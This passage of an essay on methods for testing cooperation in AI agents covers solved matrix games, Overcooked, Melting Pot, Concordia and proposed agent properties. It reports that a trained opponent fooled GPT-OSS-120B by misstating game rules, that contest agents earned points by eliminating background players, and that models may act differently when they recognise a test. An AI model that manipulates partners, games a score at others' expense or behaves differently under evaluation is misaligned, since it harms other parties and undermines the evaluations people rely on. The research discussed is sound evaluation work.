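| Always cooperate | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Random | 15 | 30 | 21.8 | 30 |
| Average | 18.8 | 26 | 22.7 | 30 |

Always defecting has the highest average of the three strategies, because it is the best response to three of the four partners. A tester who reports only the average would rank an agent that can't sustain cooperation above one that can. The tester needs to report the score against each partner separately or add more partners that reward cooperation.

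A panel is also useless if the same strategy is best against everyone on it. At a discount factor of 0.2, a selfish agent should defect against all four partners, so we can't tell from the test whether it noticed which one it was playing. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) requires that in any test of whether agents model their partners, the best policy must depend on partner traits that the agent can't see directly.

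Partners written by hand can miss weaknesses that nobody thought of. For example, an agent that defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row cooperates with tit-for-tat and stops cooperating with a constant defector after two rounds. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers the punishment, so the partner averages 4 points a round while the agent averages 1.5. The panel should therefore include an opponent that has learned to exploit others.

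One way to get such an opponent is to train agents by naive multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns to raise its own reward and ignores that the others are learning too. Piche and colleagues did this for Trust-and-Split, a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins, because nobody can write down a complete defecting strategy for a conversation. Two greedy agents trained this way earned 27.5 points each when they played each other. Agents trained to maximise the joint reward earned 49.9 each when paired together, but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, 10 points less than if they had been greedy too. The greedy agent earned 50.6 in that pairing. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method intended to teach reciprocity, earned 26.2 against greedy opponents, slightly less than the 27.5 that greedy agents earned.

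A harder test freezes the agent being tested and trains an opponent against it. Piche and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model, run at low reasoning effort. The opponent began to exploit the model after roughly 50 training steps. One of its tricks was to misstate the rule that decided which player valued the coins more, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

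Writing the simpler partners as programs is safer than asking a language model to play them. If a partner sometimes departs from its stated strategy, the best response to it may differ from the one in the answer key. Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. This worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma, but similar prompts didn't produce robust cooperation in their two bargaining games.

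### Scoring by regret

Points are hard to compare between fixtures, because 10 points is a perfect score against a constant defector but a poor one against tit-for-tat. Regret, the best attainable score minus the agent's score, partly solves this. Against tit-for-tat at a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating earns 30, alternating 26.3 and defecting 14, so alternating has a regret of 3.7 and defecting a regret of 16.

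Whether a regret of 3.7 is large depends on how much was at stake. Dividing it by the 16-point gap between the best strategy and always defecting gives 0.23, on a scale where 0 means perfect play and 1 means play as bad as always defecting. In games where defection is the right answer, the gap is measured from always cooperating instead. Multiplying the payoffs by ten raises the regret to 37 and the gap to 160 but leaves the ratio at 0.23, so an agent's score should be the same across versions of a fixture that differ only in payoff scale.

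*ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, applies a similar idea to games too large to solve. It compares the agent with an approximate best response to each partner, because a raw average doesn't account for some partners cooperating much better than others. It also recommends reporting the spread of scores across partners.

The next table shows how five simple policies score on this scale. A policy passes if its score is at most 0.15. This allows for an agent that doesn't know its partner and so loses 1 point out of 10 by cooperating once with a constant defector before it stops. The second column of results shows the scores when the tester swaps the meanings of "action1" and "action2".

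| Policy | Tit-for-tat, 0.9 | Tit-for-tat, 0.9, labels exchanged | Tit-for-tat, 0.5 | Always cooperate, 0.9 | Always defect, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Pass (0) | Pass (0) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) |
| Always defect | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Pass (0) | Pass (0) |
| Always "action1" | Pass (0) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) |
| Alternate, starting with defection | Fail (0.23) | Fail (0.23) | Pass (0) | Fail (0.47) | Fail (0.47) |
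| Tit-for-tat | Pass (0) | Pass (0) | Fail (1) | Fail (1) | Pass (0.10) |

Every policy fails at least two fixtures. Tit-for-tat does best, but it fails when the future matters less and when the partner would tolerate exploitation. (A tester who doesn't want agents to exploit a generous partner should change the objective rather than quietly drop that fixture.)

Counting the moves that match the answer key can make an agent look better or worse than it is, though it would be simpler than measuring regret. Against tit-for-tat at a discount factor of 0.7, half of an alternating agent's moves differ from the best policy's, yet its normalised regret is only 0.07. Against grim trigger at 0.9, an agent that defects in the first round and then plays perfectly makes only one mistake, but its normalised regret is 1.

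### Testing the tests

An error in the answer key looks like an error by the agent, so the tester should run some known policies through the suite before any trained agent. The computed best policy should have a regret of zero in every game. If it doesn't, there is a mistake in the key or in the program that runs the game. The constant policies and a random one should fail wherever the calculation predicts they will.

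It is also worth checking that an agent can pass the test. Suppose the panel includes both an unconditional cooperator and grim trigger, and the agent isn't told which it is facing and can tell them apart only by defecting. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cooperates for k rounds and then defects forever has a normalised regret of 1 − 0.9^k against the unconditional cooperator, because it starts exploiting its partner too late. Against grim trigger its regret is 0.9^k, because it loses all later cooperation. The two regrets add up to 1 for every k, and no other policy has a smaller total, so no agent can score below 0.5 on both. A test that requires regret of at most 0.15 against each partner is therefore impossible to pass. The tester can fix this by telling the agent which partner it is facing, dropping one of the two partners, or measuring regret against the best policy available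 to an agent with the same information.

The reverse problem is a fixture that an agent can pass without the ability the fixture is meant to measure. Running a policy that lacks the ability will reveal this. For instance, an agent with no memory should fail a test of memory.

### Hand-written tests in Overcooked

*Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) is the best model for extending this approach to a game too complicated to solve by hand. Knott and colleagues based their tests on the ones software engineers write for unusual inputs. They used Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it in a dish, and both receive the same reward.

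They began by listing situations that an agent ought to handle, such as a finished soup left on a counter or a partner who has stopped moving. They turned each into one or two concrete positions in which the correct behaviour would be obvious to a person, and added a time limit. Then they watched trained agents play, and played with them, to find more situations. The final suite had ten kinds of test in three classes:

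- Tests of robustness to states, where the right action is roughly the same whoever the partner is. For example, the agent is holding an object it doesn't need and should put it down.
- Tests of robustness to partners, where the right action depends on what the partner is doing. For example, the agent is blocking the partner's path and should move.
- Tests of robustness to partners that require memory. The partner stands still or moves at random, and the agent should notice this and take over the partner's tasks.

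Knott and colleagues made several versions of each situation, with small differences in where the cooks and objects started. One or two versions would be enough to test ordinary software, but a learned policy can change its behaviour because of a detail that should be irrelevant. The versions serve the same purpose as renamed actions in a matrix game. Knott and colleagues also discarded situations with no clear answer. For example, if the partner is carrying a dish, the agent should fetch an onion, but if the partner's hands are empty, fetching either could be right.

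Each agent's score was its share of successes over 50 attempts per test. The trained agents were neural networks that had learned by playing with models of human partners, and none scored above 65%. These were small networks from 2021, so the figure doesn't show what current agents can do. The comparison between training methods is more likely to still hold. Starting each training game from a position in a game between human players raised the test scores in nearly every category, but the agents' average reward with a separate set of partners stayed the same or fell. A tester who looked only at average reward would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful.

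Knott and colleagues checked the suite by running a planning agent, which lists the tasks to be done and works out how to do them using hand-written rules. It scored 86% on states, 95% on partners and 75% on the tests requiring memory. They took these results as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour, which seems right for the first two classes. The 75% is more of a problem, because the agent had almost no memory and used the past only to notice that it was stuck and make a random move. An agent can evidently pass most of the memory tests with that little memory, perhaps because taking over the partner's tasks is often sensible anyway.

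The tester could pair two tests that start from the same kitchen scene but follow different histories. In one, the partner has been standing still with a soup for a long time, so the agent should work around the partner. In the other, the partner has just picked up the soup and is about to deliver it, so the agent should start on the next one. An agent with no memory can't tell the two apart, so it can't reliably pass both.

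The answers in this suite also have weaker support than those for a matrix game, because they rest on human judgement about what is obviously right and nobody computed what the alternatives would have earned. Knott and colleagues accept that even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is robust, since the tests can't cover every situation.

In *LLM-Coordination*, Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023) applied Knott and colleagues' method to language models. They picked 66 difficult situations from four cooperative games, including Overcooked and the card game Hanabi, and wrote three multiple-choice questions about each: one on the state of the game, one on the partner's intentions or needs, and one on the best next action. They removed anything ambiguous, as the earlier study had. The models, which date from 2023 and 2024, did best on the state of the game and worst on choosing the next action,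 where some did worse than random guessing. Separate questions help locate a failure, which matters because a model that misreads the state of the game needs a different remedy from one that misreads its partner. However, a multiple-choice question does not show whether a model would act on its answer during play.

Hayler and colleagues assembled nine games that are closer to a suite of solved games. Each isolates one difficulty, such as deciding who goes first through a narrow tunnel, and the agents have to play it. Two fairly recent models, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, often failed in seven of the nine, so games this small can be hard enough to be informative.

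### Testing retention

An agent that passes today may fail after more training. To check for this, the tester saves copies of the agent at regular intervals during training and runs every copy through the same fixtures. The fixtures must not be used in training, and they must not change between runs, because a change in the score could then come from the test instead of the agent.

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues tested agents in this way in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). Their agents moved around a simulated landscape and earned points by visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which they could discover by trial and error or by following a demonstrator who knew it. Only one order and its reverse are correct. With five spheres, an agent that guesses an order has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

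The study's fixtures were "probe tasks" that the researchers picked by hand. An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains that they chose the tasks to cover a wide range of worlds, not by how well the agents did on them, which avoids a suite that favours the agents' strengths. Frequent testing on these tasks showed that the agents' ability to learn from a demonstrator dropped after about 100 hours of training, when the training tasks started to get harder, and recovered at around 150 hours. A single test could have missed the drop or suggested that the agents had lost the skill permanently.

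Keeping probe tasks out of training was easy in such a large world. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, there were about three million ways to place and colour five spheres even in a flat, empty landscape, and training used at most 50 of them. The prisoner's dilemma lacks that variety, so a tester who wants unseen matrix games has to reserve particular payoffs, discount factors and partners before training begins.

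The agents in this study also had to remember what they had learned from another player. Bhoopchand and colleagues scored each agent with the demonstrator present throughout, with the demonstrator leaving halfway, and alone. Their measure is

The measure averages the agent's scores with the demonstrator present throughout and with the demonstrator leaving halfway, subtracts the agent's score alone, and divides the result by the demonstrator's score.

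An agent that ignores the demonstrator scores about 0. One that follows perfectly but cannot continue alone scores 0.75, because it earns the full score in the first condition and half of it in the second. One that follows and then continues alone scores about 1.

A separate test measured recall, the ability to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour after the demonstrator has gone. It ran for ten consecutive trials, with the demonstrator present only in the first. Agents whose demonstrators had come and gone during training kept scoring well for several trials, but those whose demonstrators had always been present failed as soon as they were alone.

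An agent can have good recall and still remember the wrong thing. When the demonstrator showed a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept repeating it afterwards. A retention test should therefore score what the agent does against the answer key, not only against what it did before.

The score can also fall because the agent has improved. In one experiment on a single simple kind of task, the score rose to nearly 1 and then fell back towards 0 while the agent's points kept increasing, because the agent had learned to find the order by itself and no longer needed help. Bhoopchand and colleagues also note that their agents may have memorised either the order of the spheres or only a route across the landscape. To distinguish these, they suggest moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves, so that the old route would be wrong but the order would still be right.

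The same approach works for a change of partner. Suppose an agent plays tit-for-tat, then a constant defector, and then tit-for-tat again, each time knowing who its partner is. Against the defector it should defect. When tit-for-tat returns, it copies the agent's last move and opens with a defection. The agent should cooperate anyway, accepting 0 points for one round and collecting 3 in each round after that, for a total of 27 at a discount factor of 0.9. Continuing to defect earns 10. An agent that plays tit-for-tat passes the first stage but fails the last, because both players keep copying each other's defections. If the tester restarts the game when the partner returns, tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and the same agent passes, so the answer key has to specify whether the history carries over.

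An agent that learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and then trained only against defectors may defect from the start when retested with tit-for-tat. This counts as forgetting if the agent could tell which partner it was facing. If it couldn't, it has adapted sensibly to the partners it now expects. Forgetting should be measured only in agents that passed the test before the extra training, because the others had not learned to cooperate in the first place.

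### How many training runs

Two agents trained by the same method can learn different strategies because training involves chance. A number called the seed determines the random choices in a training run, so repeating the training with several seeds shows how often the method works.

The average over seeds can hide this. Piche and colleagues trained eight agents with Advantage Alignment on a game in which players divide items without exchanging messages. Two of the eight runs stayed at the level of constant defectors, who earned 82.5 points. The eight agents averaged 109.8 points when playing each other, with a standard deviation of 17.5, so the other six must have averaged about 119. From the mean alone, a reader could conclude that the method usually gets most of the way to full cooperation. But anyone who trains one agent will get one result or the other, so the share of runs that pass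 is a better estimate of their chance of success.

Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a numerical mismatch that built up during training and often left the models unable to follow the required format. Testers should count invalid outputs separately from wrong moves, or they may mistake a broken agent for a selfish one.

There is no agreed number of seeds. Knott and colleagues used five, Piche and colleagues eight in their main experiments, and Bhoopchand and colleagues ten for most comparisons. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) used 30 agents for each of two methods. If a method fails in a quarter of runs, there is a 24% chance that none of five seeds will fail, and a 6% chance that none of ten will. If six of eight seeds pass, the 95% confidence interval for the true pass rate runs from 35% to 97%.

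Ten seeds therefore seem a sensible minimum for finding out whether a method often fails. Showing that it nearly always works takes more. If all ten seeds pass, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true pass rate is above 74%. If thirty out of thirty pass, that bound rises to 90%.

Playing more games with the same agents does not replace doing more training runs. Pairing 60 agents in every combination gives 3,600 results, but if 30 agents came from each method, there are still only 30 independent training runs per method. Similarly, repeating each test 50 times gives a better estimate of how one agent behaves, but no information about what the next training run will produce.

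Computing time is the main obstacle, and small games need much less of it. Piche and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each run of the prisoner's dilemma and about 48 for each run of Trust-and-Split. Thirty seeds would take 180 hours for the first game and 1,440 for the second.

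## Testing with unfamiliar partners in richer worlds

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) includes a version of the prisoner's dilemma that is harder because players have to move around to play it. Eight players roam a map and pick up green objects, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player fires a beam at another, the two play a round with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the same payoffs Tennant and colleagues used. The share of green objects a player carries determines how far it cooperates. For example, a player with three green objects and one red one who meets a partner with only green ones earns 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 3.25 points.

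Players cannot see what the others are carrying, so they have to watch what a stranger picks up before deciding whether to approach. They can see nine squares ahead but only one behind. After most encounters, the player with the lower payoff drops out for 200 of the game's 1,000 steps, so an exploited player loses time as well as points. The thresholds for the two-button game no longer apply, and nobody has calculated new ones.

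Supporters of the second view of how to test cooperation start from worlds like this. They think social skill shows mainly in situations that a payoff table leaves out, such as choosing whom to deal with. In one of their games, six players must pair up to row across a river in eight consecutive races. In one test, four of a newcomer's five possible partners row badly and one rows well. The newcomer can try a different partner in each race, or watch the other boats during the first race to find the good rower.

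A high score in training may show only that agents that learned together have got used to each other's habits. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on the group's average reward and others on their own reward. In a version of the stag hunt where agents walk around, two of the types trained on group reward did about as well in training as the same types trained on their own reward. But when paired with strangers, the group-reward agents scored much closer to random play. They had only met cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them.

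The third argument is that new tests are easier to make when there are several agents. Building a new test world takes about as much work as designing a small computer game, so adding tests for single agents takes a lot of work. With several agents, each one's behaviour is part of the others' environment, so a tester can make a new test by replacing the other players without changing the world itself. The tester can train the replacements by reinforcement learning. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 tests from 21 worlds in this way. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an enlarged suite of more than 250 tests in over 50 worlds.

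### How Melting Pot works

Each Melting Pot test, called a scenario, combines a substrate (the physical world, with its map, objects and rules) with a background population (players that the designers trained beforehand). The agents under test are the focal population. Developers may train them in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but not with the background players. The agents therefore know the substrate before they first meet those players, so unfamiliar surroundings can't explain a failure.

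In resident mode the focal players outnumber the background players, and in visitor mode they are outnumbered. Leibo and colleagues explain why both matter with the example of a self-driving car company, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, when a habit that is harmless in one car may be disastrous in thousands. The 2021 version also had a mode in which every player was a copy of the same agent. This exposed agents that had learned one half of a division of labour and relied on others to do the rest.

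To make a background player, the designers decide how it should behave, choose a reward that produces this behaviour, train the player, and check the result over 10 to 30 games. When a behaviour is too complicated for a single reward, they train several simple behaviours and write a short script that switches between them. One such player cleans a river only while others are cleaning it.

### One world with two kinds of company

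That player is from Clean Up, a public goods game played on a map. Seven players earn a point for each apple they eat. The apples grow in an orchard next to a river that steadily gets dirtier. The dirtier the river, the more slowly the apples grow, until they stop altogether. Everyone wants the river clean, but players have to leave the orchard to clean it, so each would prefer that someone else do it.

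In scenario 0, three focal players visit four altruists, who spend much of their time cleaning and don't react if the focal players never help. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the focal players should just eat, which is best for the group as well as for themselves. In scenario 1, four focal players live with three free riders, who eat but never clean, so the focal players have to do all the cleaning. One good strategy is for all four to clean at once, so that apples grow faster than the free riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return.

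The two scenarios work like the paired fixtures in the previous section. Agents that always clean waste time in the first, and agents that never clean get few or no apples in the second. The designers worked out the right behavior in each scenario by reasoning about the game, much as Knott and colleagues did for Overcooked. They did not calculate how many apples a perfect group would collect, so a group's score doesn't show how close it came to the best possible result.

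Melting Pot's main score is the average number of points per focal player, excluding the background players. In scenario 1 this rewards the four cleaners as a team, but each of them would still do better if the other three cleaned. An agent trained only on its own points has therefore learned a different objective from the one the test measures. This may partly explain why, in both versions of the suite, only agents trained on the group's reward did significantly better than random play in Clean Up.

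Simple arithmetic can still settle some questions in these worlds. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players tend 348 berry plants in three colours. A berry's chance of ripening at each step is 0.000005 times the number of plants of its colour, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as an even mix. In one scenario, four visitors join twelve players who plant green. The visitors earn 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other. If everyone eats berries regardless of colour, a visitor earns an average of 4/3 points per berry from the even mix and 1 point per berry from an all-green field. The all-green field is therefore worth 3 ÷ 4/3 = 2.25 times as much to the visitors. This supports the designers' view that the visitors should accept green. The calculation does not give the score a good visitor would reach, which also depends on walking distances, competition for berries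 and fights.

### What a score of 1 means

Without a calculated best score, Melting Pot compares agents with one another. In each scenario the worst agent gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between:

score = (agent's points − worst agent's points) / (best agent's points − worst agent's points).

Two agents are meant to mark the ends of this scale. One picks its moves at random. The other, called an exploiter, trains for a billion steps in the test scenario itself, which the agents under test are not allowed to do. Because the exploiter's best response is learned, it may fall well short of the best possible play.

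Suppose random players average 20 apples, exploiters 120 and the tested agents 70. The tested agents score 0.5. If perfect play would collect 420 apples, the tested agents have achieved only an eighth of the possible improvement over random play, and the exploiters, who score 1, only a quarter.

Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that this happens. In Clean Up's scenario 1, the exploiters did no better than random players. Leibo and colleagues had already seen exploiters fail in Clean Up and attributed it to their selfish training, which doesn't suit a game that requires cooperation. In competitive games, the problem was that exploiters face strong opponents from the start, while agents that train against each other start with opponents as weak as themselves. The training method also matters. In five scenarios based on rock, paper, scissors, exploiters trained by one method did no better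 than random, while exploiters trained by another did very well. A developer who had only the first kind would have had a much lower ceiling without being able to tell.

In one cooking scenario, the random agent, which ignores everything it sees, got the best score, 1. This happened because it stayed out of the way of competent background cooks, while the trained agents interfered with them.

The bottom of the scale can also make weak agents look strong. In Coins, agents that defect end up with about 0 points and agents that cooperate earn a large positive total, but a random agent loses heavily. If the random agent had −100 points, a group of defectors 0 and the best agent tested 5, the defectors would score 100/105, or 0.95. All the trained agents scored well in Coins for this reason, but Agapiou and colleagues watched them play and saw that none had learned to cooperate.

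A score of 1 in Melting Pot therefore means that an agent did at least as well as every other agent tried in that scenario, not that it played well or cooperated. Comparing scores is still useful. If one training method leads to higher earnings than another with the same strangers in the same world, that difference is real and may be all a developer needs to know.

Even so, rankings can depend on details that have little to do with social skill. Of three learning methods, the most basic came last on average in 2021 and first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main cause was a component that rescales rewards during training, which the method lacked in 2021. Agents trained on the group's reward also went from doing badly in the stag hunt to doing best there. It is hard to say why, because the scenarios and the training setup had both changed.

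### The Melting Pot contest

A public contest in 2023 tested the approach on teams that were trying to win. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Melting Pot Contest*. The teams submitted agents for the substrates Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest, the walking prisoner's dilemma and Territory: Rooms. In Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls for points and can shoot one another out of the game.

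The contest had three phases:

- In the development phase, 73 teams tested their agents on 22 public scenarios, with 4 episodes per submission.
- In the practice phase, which lasted ten days, 23 teams received scores on 12 of 51 held-out scenarios, with 20 episodes per submission, and could adjust their agents in response.
- In the final phase, the 23 teams each chose up to three of their earlier submissions. The organisers ran these on all 51 held-out scenarios, with 80 episodes per submission, and counted each team's best.

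The organisers set the score so that anything above 1.0 beat the best baseline agent from *Melting Pot 2.0*. Eight of the 23 teams managed this in the final.

The top-ranked approach involved no learning. Its developers wrote four policies by hand, one for each substrate, and improved them by watching them play and correcting what went wrong. The entry from a team called Marlshmallows fits this description. In Territory: Rooms, its agents began by turning and firing a harmless beam in a fixed sequence. They treated any neighbour who didn't do the same as a background player, and tried to shoot it and take over its walls. In Clean Up, they lined up along a wall, and at step 35 the two closest to the water became the cleaners. In the prisoner's dilemma, they preferred red objects, so two of them that met holding only red would earn 1 point each, whereas two cooperators would earn 3 each.

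A hand-written policy is legitimate, and these policies did earn points with partners they had never met. Solved games don't rule out such policies either, since a short program that runs value iteration would pass every fixture in the previous section. But a tester who knew the game's solution would know that the program was playing correctly under the stated objective. The contest organisers knew only that the leading entry had beaten the baselines, and they had to watch videos and examine other measures to find out how the leading entries behaved.

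Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. But they ranked teams by the focal players' points alone, and teams that scored well often left the background players with little. The problem was worst with hand-written policies. In one video, two focal agents kill the only background player and then share the territory.

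The organisers had chosen scenarios in which agents could achieve their goals while promoting social welfare, but agents could also achieve them without promoting it. Working out the best play in even a toy version of Territory would probably have revealed this problem before the contest, because the best play is easy to find when a team gains from an outsider's walls and loses nothing if the outsider dies.

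Averaging over substrates also hid uneven performance. The top two teams did extremely well in some substrates and badly in others, and the highest-ranked team was the weakest in the prisoner's dilemma among the eight whose abilities the organisers profiled. The held-out test was also less strict than it sounds, because teams had already received scores on nearly a quarter of the final scenarios. The organisers also suspect that the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones more than intended.

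Trivedi and colleagues say they expected learning agents, which would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and did not allow for hand-written ones. For future contests they recommend ranking teams by substrate, making the scenarios more varied and using several measures of welfare, including what the background players earn. Leibo and colleagues suggested background players' earnings as a secondary measure in 2021. This measure can't replace the main score, because the background population would also look well treated if three free riders in it ate all the apples, but reporting both would at least show who gained and who lost.

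The organisers also argue that hand-written policies won because the rules of the four games were easy to understand, and that trained agents might do better in a more complex world. This seems plausible, but the contest didn't test it.

### Language-model agents in Concordia

The next contest, held in 2024, used a world where a fixed script is much harder to write. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which each agent reads a description of its surroundings and writes in ordinary language what it will try to do. A program called the Game Master then determines what happens. The contest had five families of scenarios.

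| Family | Situation |
|---|---|
| Reality Show | Contestants talk, then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt |
| Pub Coordination | Friends with different favourites choose a pub, and some pubs close unexpectedly |
| Haggling | Fruit merchants negotiate prices over several rounds |
| Labor Collective Action | Workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning today's pay |
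| State Formation | Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and their elders need the support of other villagers |

All 25 teams had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, so richer teams couldn't buy a better one. The teams competed on the code around the model, which managed the agent's memory and determined the model's prompts.

The final evaluation used 14 held-out scenarios, again with resident and visitor modes. The organisers changed the time, the place, the number of players and the background characters, but kept the five underlying problems. Concordia varies both the setting and the partners, whereas Melting Pot deliberately keeps the setting fixed.

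Smith and colleagues also tried to close the gap left by the earlier contest. They aimed for scenarios in which an agent does well if, and only if, it takes opportunities for mutual gain. They also decided in advance which strategies counted as cooperative, which brings the test closer again to having known answers. They included some uncooperative groups to check whether agents could adapt when there was nothing to gain from cooperating.

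Smith and colleagues also used a different scale. Instead of comparing agents with one another, they set 0 at the lowest score theoretically possible in a scenario and 1 at the highest. The average agent scored 0.426. This scale is an improvement because its ends stay fixed when a new agent enters, but the highest theoretical score may be out of reach with a particular partner. In the solved prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a player's total can be anything from 0 to 50, but the best reply to a constant defector earns 10. An agent that played perfectly against this defector would have zero regret but score only 0.2 on Concordia's scale. The average of 0.426 therefore doesn't show how much better the agents could have done with the partners they had.

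Smith and colleagues based the ranking on Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 100 points higher normally wins about 64% of the time. Five leading entries and a baseline called the rational agent then played each other in a final tournament.

| Entry | First round: rank (rating) | Final: rank (rating) |
|---|---|---|
| taehun cgcal | 4 (1564) | 1 (1561) |
| fluffyagent | 2 (1577) | 2 (1538) |
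| hgyun loss aversion agent | 5 (1562) | 3 (1533) |
| SSCT super agent | 3 (1566) | 4 (1476) |
| rational agent (baseline) | 16 (1477) | 5 (1459) |
| in2ai megamind | 1 (1588) | 6 (1433) |

The agent that led the first round came last in the final, below the baseline. Smith and colleagues also counted the results with three voting rules, which placed that agent fourth of six. The winner of the final came first under every rule, but its position in the first round ranged from second to thirteenth depending on how they counted. An agent's regret against a fixed partner doesn't depend on who else entered or on how anyone combines the rankings.

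Most entries added little to the baseline. Only five did significantly better than the rational agent, and many did worse.

To look for the causes, Smith and colleagues labelled each family, before seeing any results, with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents did worse where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

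But with only five families, a tester can't easily separate an ability from the situations that required it. Only the pub scenarios were labeled as testing coordination, and only the reality show as testing whether agents follow conventions. Persuasion was a label for every family except haggling. The agents may have scored low in the pub scenarios because they coordinate badly, or because the highest theoretical score was harder to reach there. A tester could distinguish these explanations by running a program with a known good strategy through the same scenarios.

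The agents' logs give more direct evidence of what went wrong. Smith and colleagues had a language model compare each agent's intended strategy with what it did. Common failures included getting distracted, making selfish decisions and losing sight of the goal. Smith and colleagues attribute many of these to the underlying model, Gemma 2, which sometimes failed to produce relevant text. Gemma 2 was small even for 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

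Several teams also reported that their agents scored much higher in the development scenarios than in the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the visible scenarios. This is the best argument for keeping some partners secret, in solved games as well.

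## Testing the abilities and dispositions behind cooperation

Smith and colleagues labelled their Concordia scenarios with the abilities each seemed to need, but they couldn't tell whether agents scored badly because they lacked an ability or because the scenario was hard. A third approach is to measure each ability by itself first. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli (2025) argues that another round of the prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to help predict how advanced agents will behave. Tilli wants researchers to study separate properties of agents, such as whether they keep promises, and find out how each affects what happens when agents interact.

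### Four objections to cooperation games

Tilli thinks the usual games are too simple to support conclusions about complicated settings. In more complicated games, however, a tester can't easily distinguish an uncooperative agent from one that reasons badly. Language models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the payoffs, and their training data probably includes discussions of the famous games. They pursue goals too weakly for a cooperative move to reveal much about their intentions. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, especially when the scenario looks nothing like its normal work.

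Tilli worries that people will take accidental cooperation by an incompetent agent as a sign of safety. The renamed actions and paired games described earlier partly address this worry. An agent that defects when the discount factor falls and cooperates again when it rises is evidently pursuing points in that game. The worry should also weaken as models become more strategic, which Tilli expects.

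It is still hard to keep tests simple and to stop agents from recognising them, because a payoff table with a stated discount factor looks very much like a test. Tilli argues that both problems are easier to avoid if the tester examines one property at a time. The tester can then use many tasks for the same property, keep each one simple, and at least sometimes make it hard to recognise as a test. For instance, to test whether an agent keeps commitments, a tester might let it promise a report by noon and then offer it a more rewarding job.

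### Five groups of properties

Tilli's list grew out of a workshop in 2025 and has 27 properties in five groups. The table gives one property from each group.

| Group | Example | Question for the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Altruism | Does the agent help others at a material cost to itself? |
| Modelling itself and others | Assessing trustworthiness | Can it judge whom to trust? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep commitments even when they are costly? |
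| Norms | Third-party sanctioning | Does it punish those who break established norms? |
| Strategy | Exploitability | How easily can other agents exploit it? |

The list, which includes deception and coercion, does not separate good properties from bad ones. Tilli says that whether a property is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the agent. For example, an agent that always keeps its promises but can't judge whom to trust may be easy to exploit.

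The proposal requires two kinds of research, one to measure how far an agent has a property and another to find out how that property affects joint outcomes. The second is needed because a tester can know that an agent is altruistic without knowing whether a group of such agents would do well. Tilli cites 2024 work by Piatti and colleagues as an example of the second kind. In that work, language-model agents reached more sustainable outcomes when they considered what would happen if everybody acted the same way.

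### Capabilities and propensities

A capability is something an agent is able to do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. For example, a model may be able to deceive but rarely do it. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat at a discount factor of 0.9 may be unable to work out that cooperation earns more, or it may be able to but inclined to defect anyway. To find out which, a tester can tell it to maximise its own points. If it then cooperates, it already had the capability, and its earlier defections reflect a propensity.

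Capabilities and propensities also need different scoring. More of a capability should not make an agent worse at a task, but an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity such as forgiveness. Two tit-for-tat players forgive too little to recover from a single mistake, while a player who forgives everything earns nothing from a constant defector. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore models success as most likely when a propensity lies within an "ideal band".

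The study shifted the propensities of six families of language models in both directions and measured the effect on their performance. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and combining them with capabilities gave better predictions than using either alone. How much a propensity matters depends on the task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives the example of benchmarks in which half the questions have no answer in the accompanying text. How readily a model answers beyond its knowledge is useful to know for these benchmarks, but may be irrelevant for other tasks.

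The propensities of current models are also a poor guide to those of future agents. They come mainly from training to be helpful and harmless, as Tilli points out, and developers may train later agents for quite different purposes.

### Inferring abilities from scores

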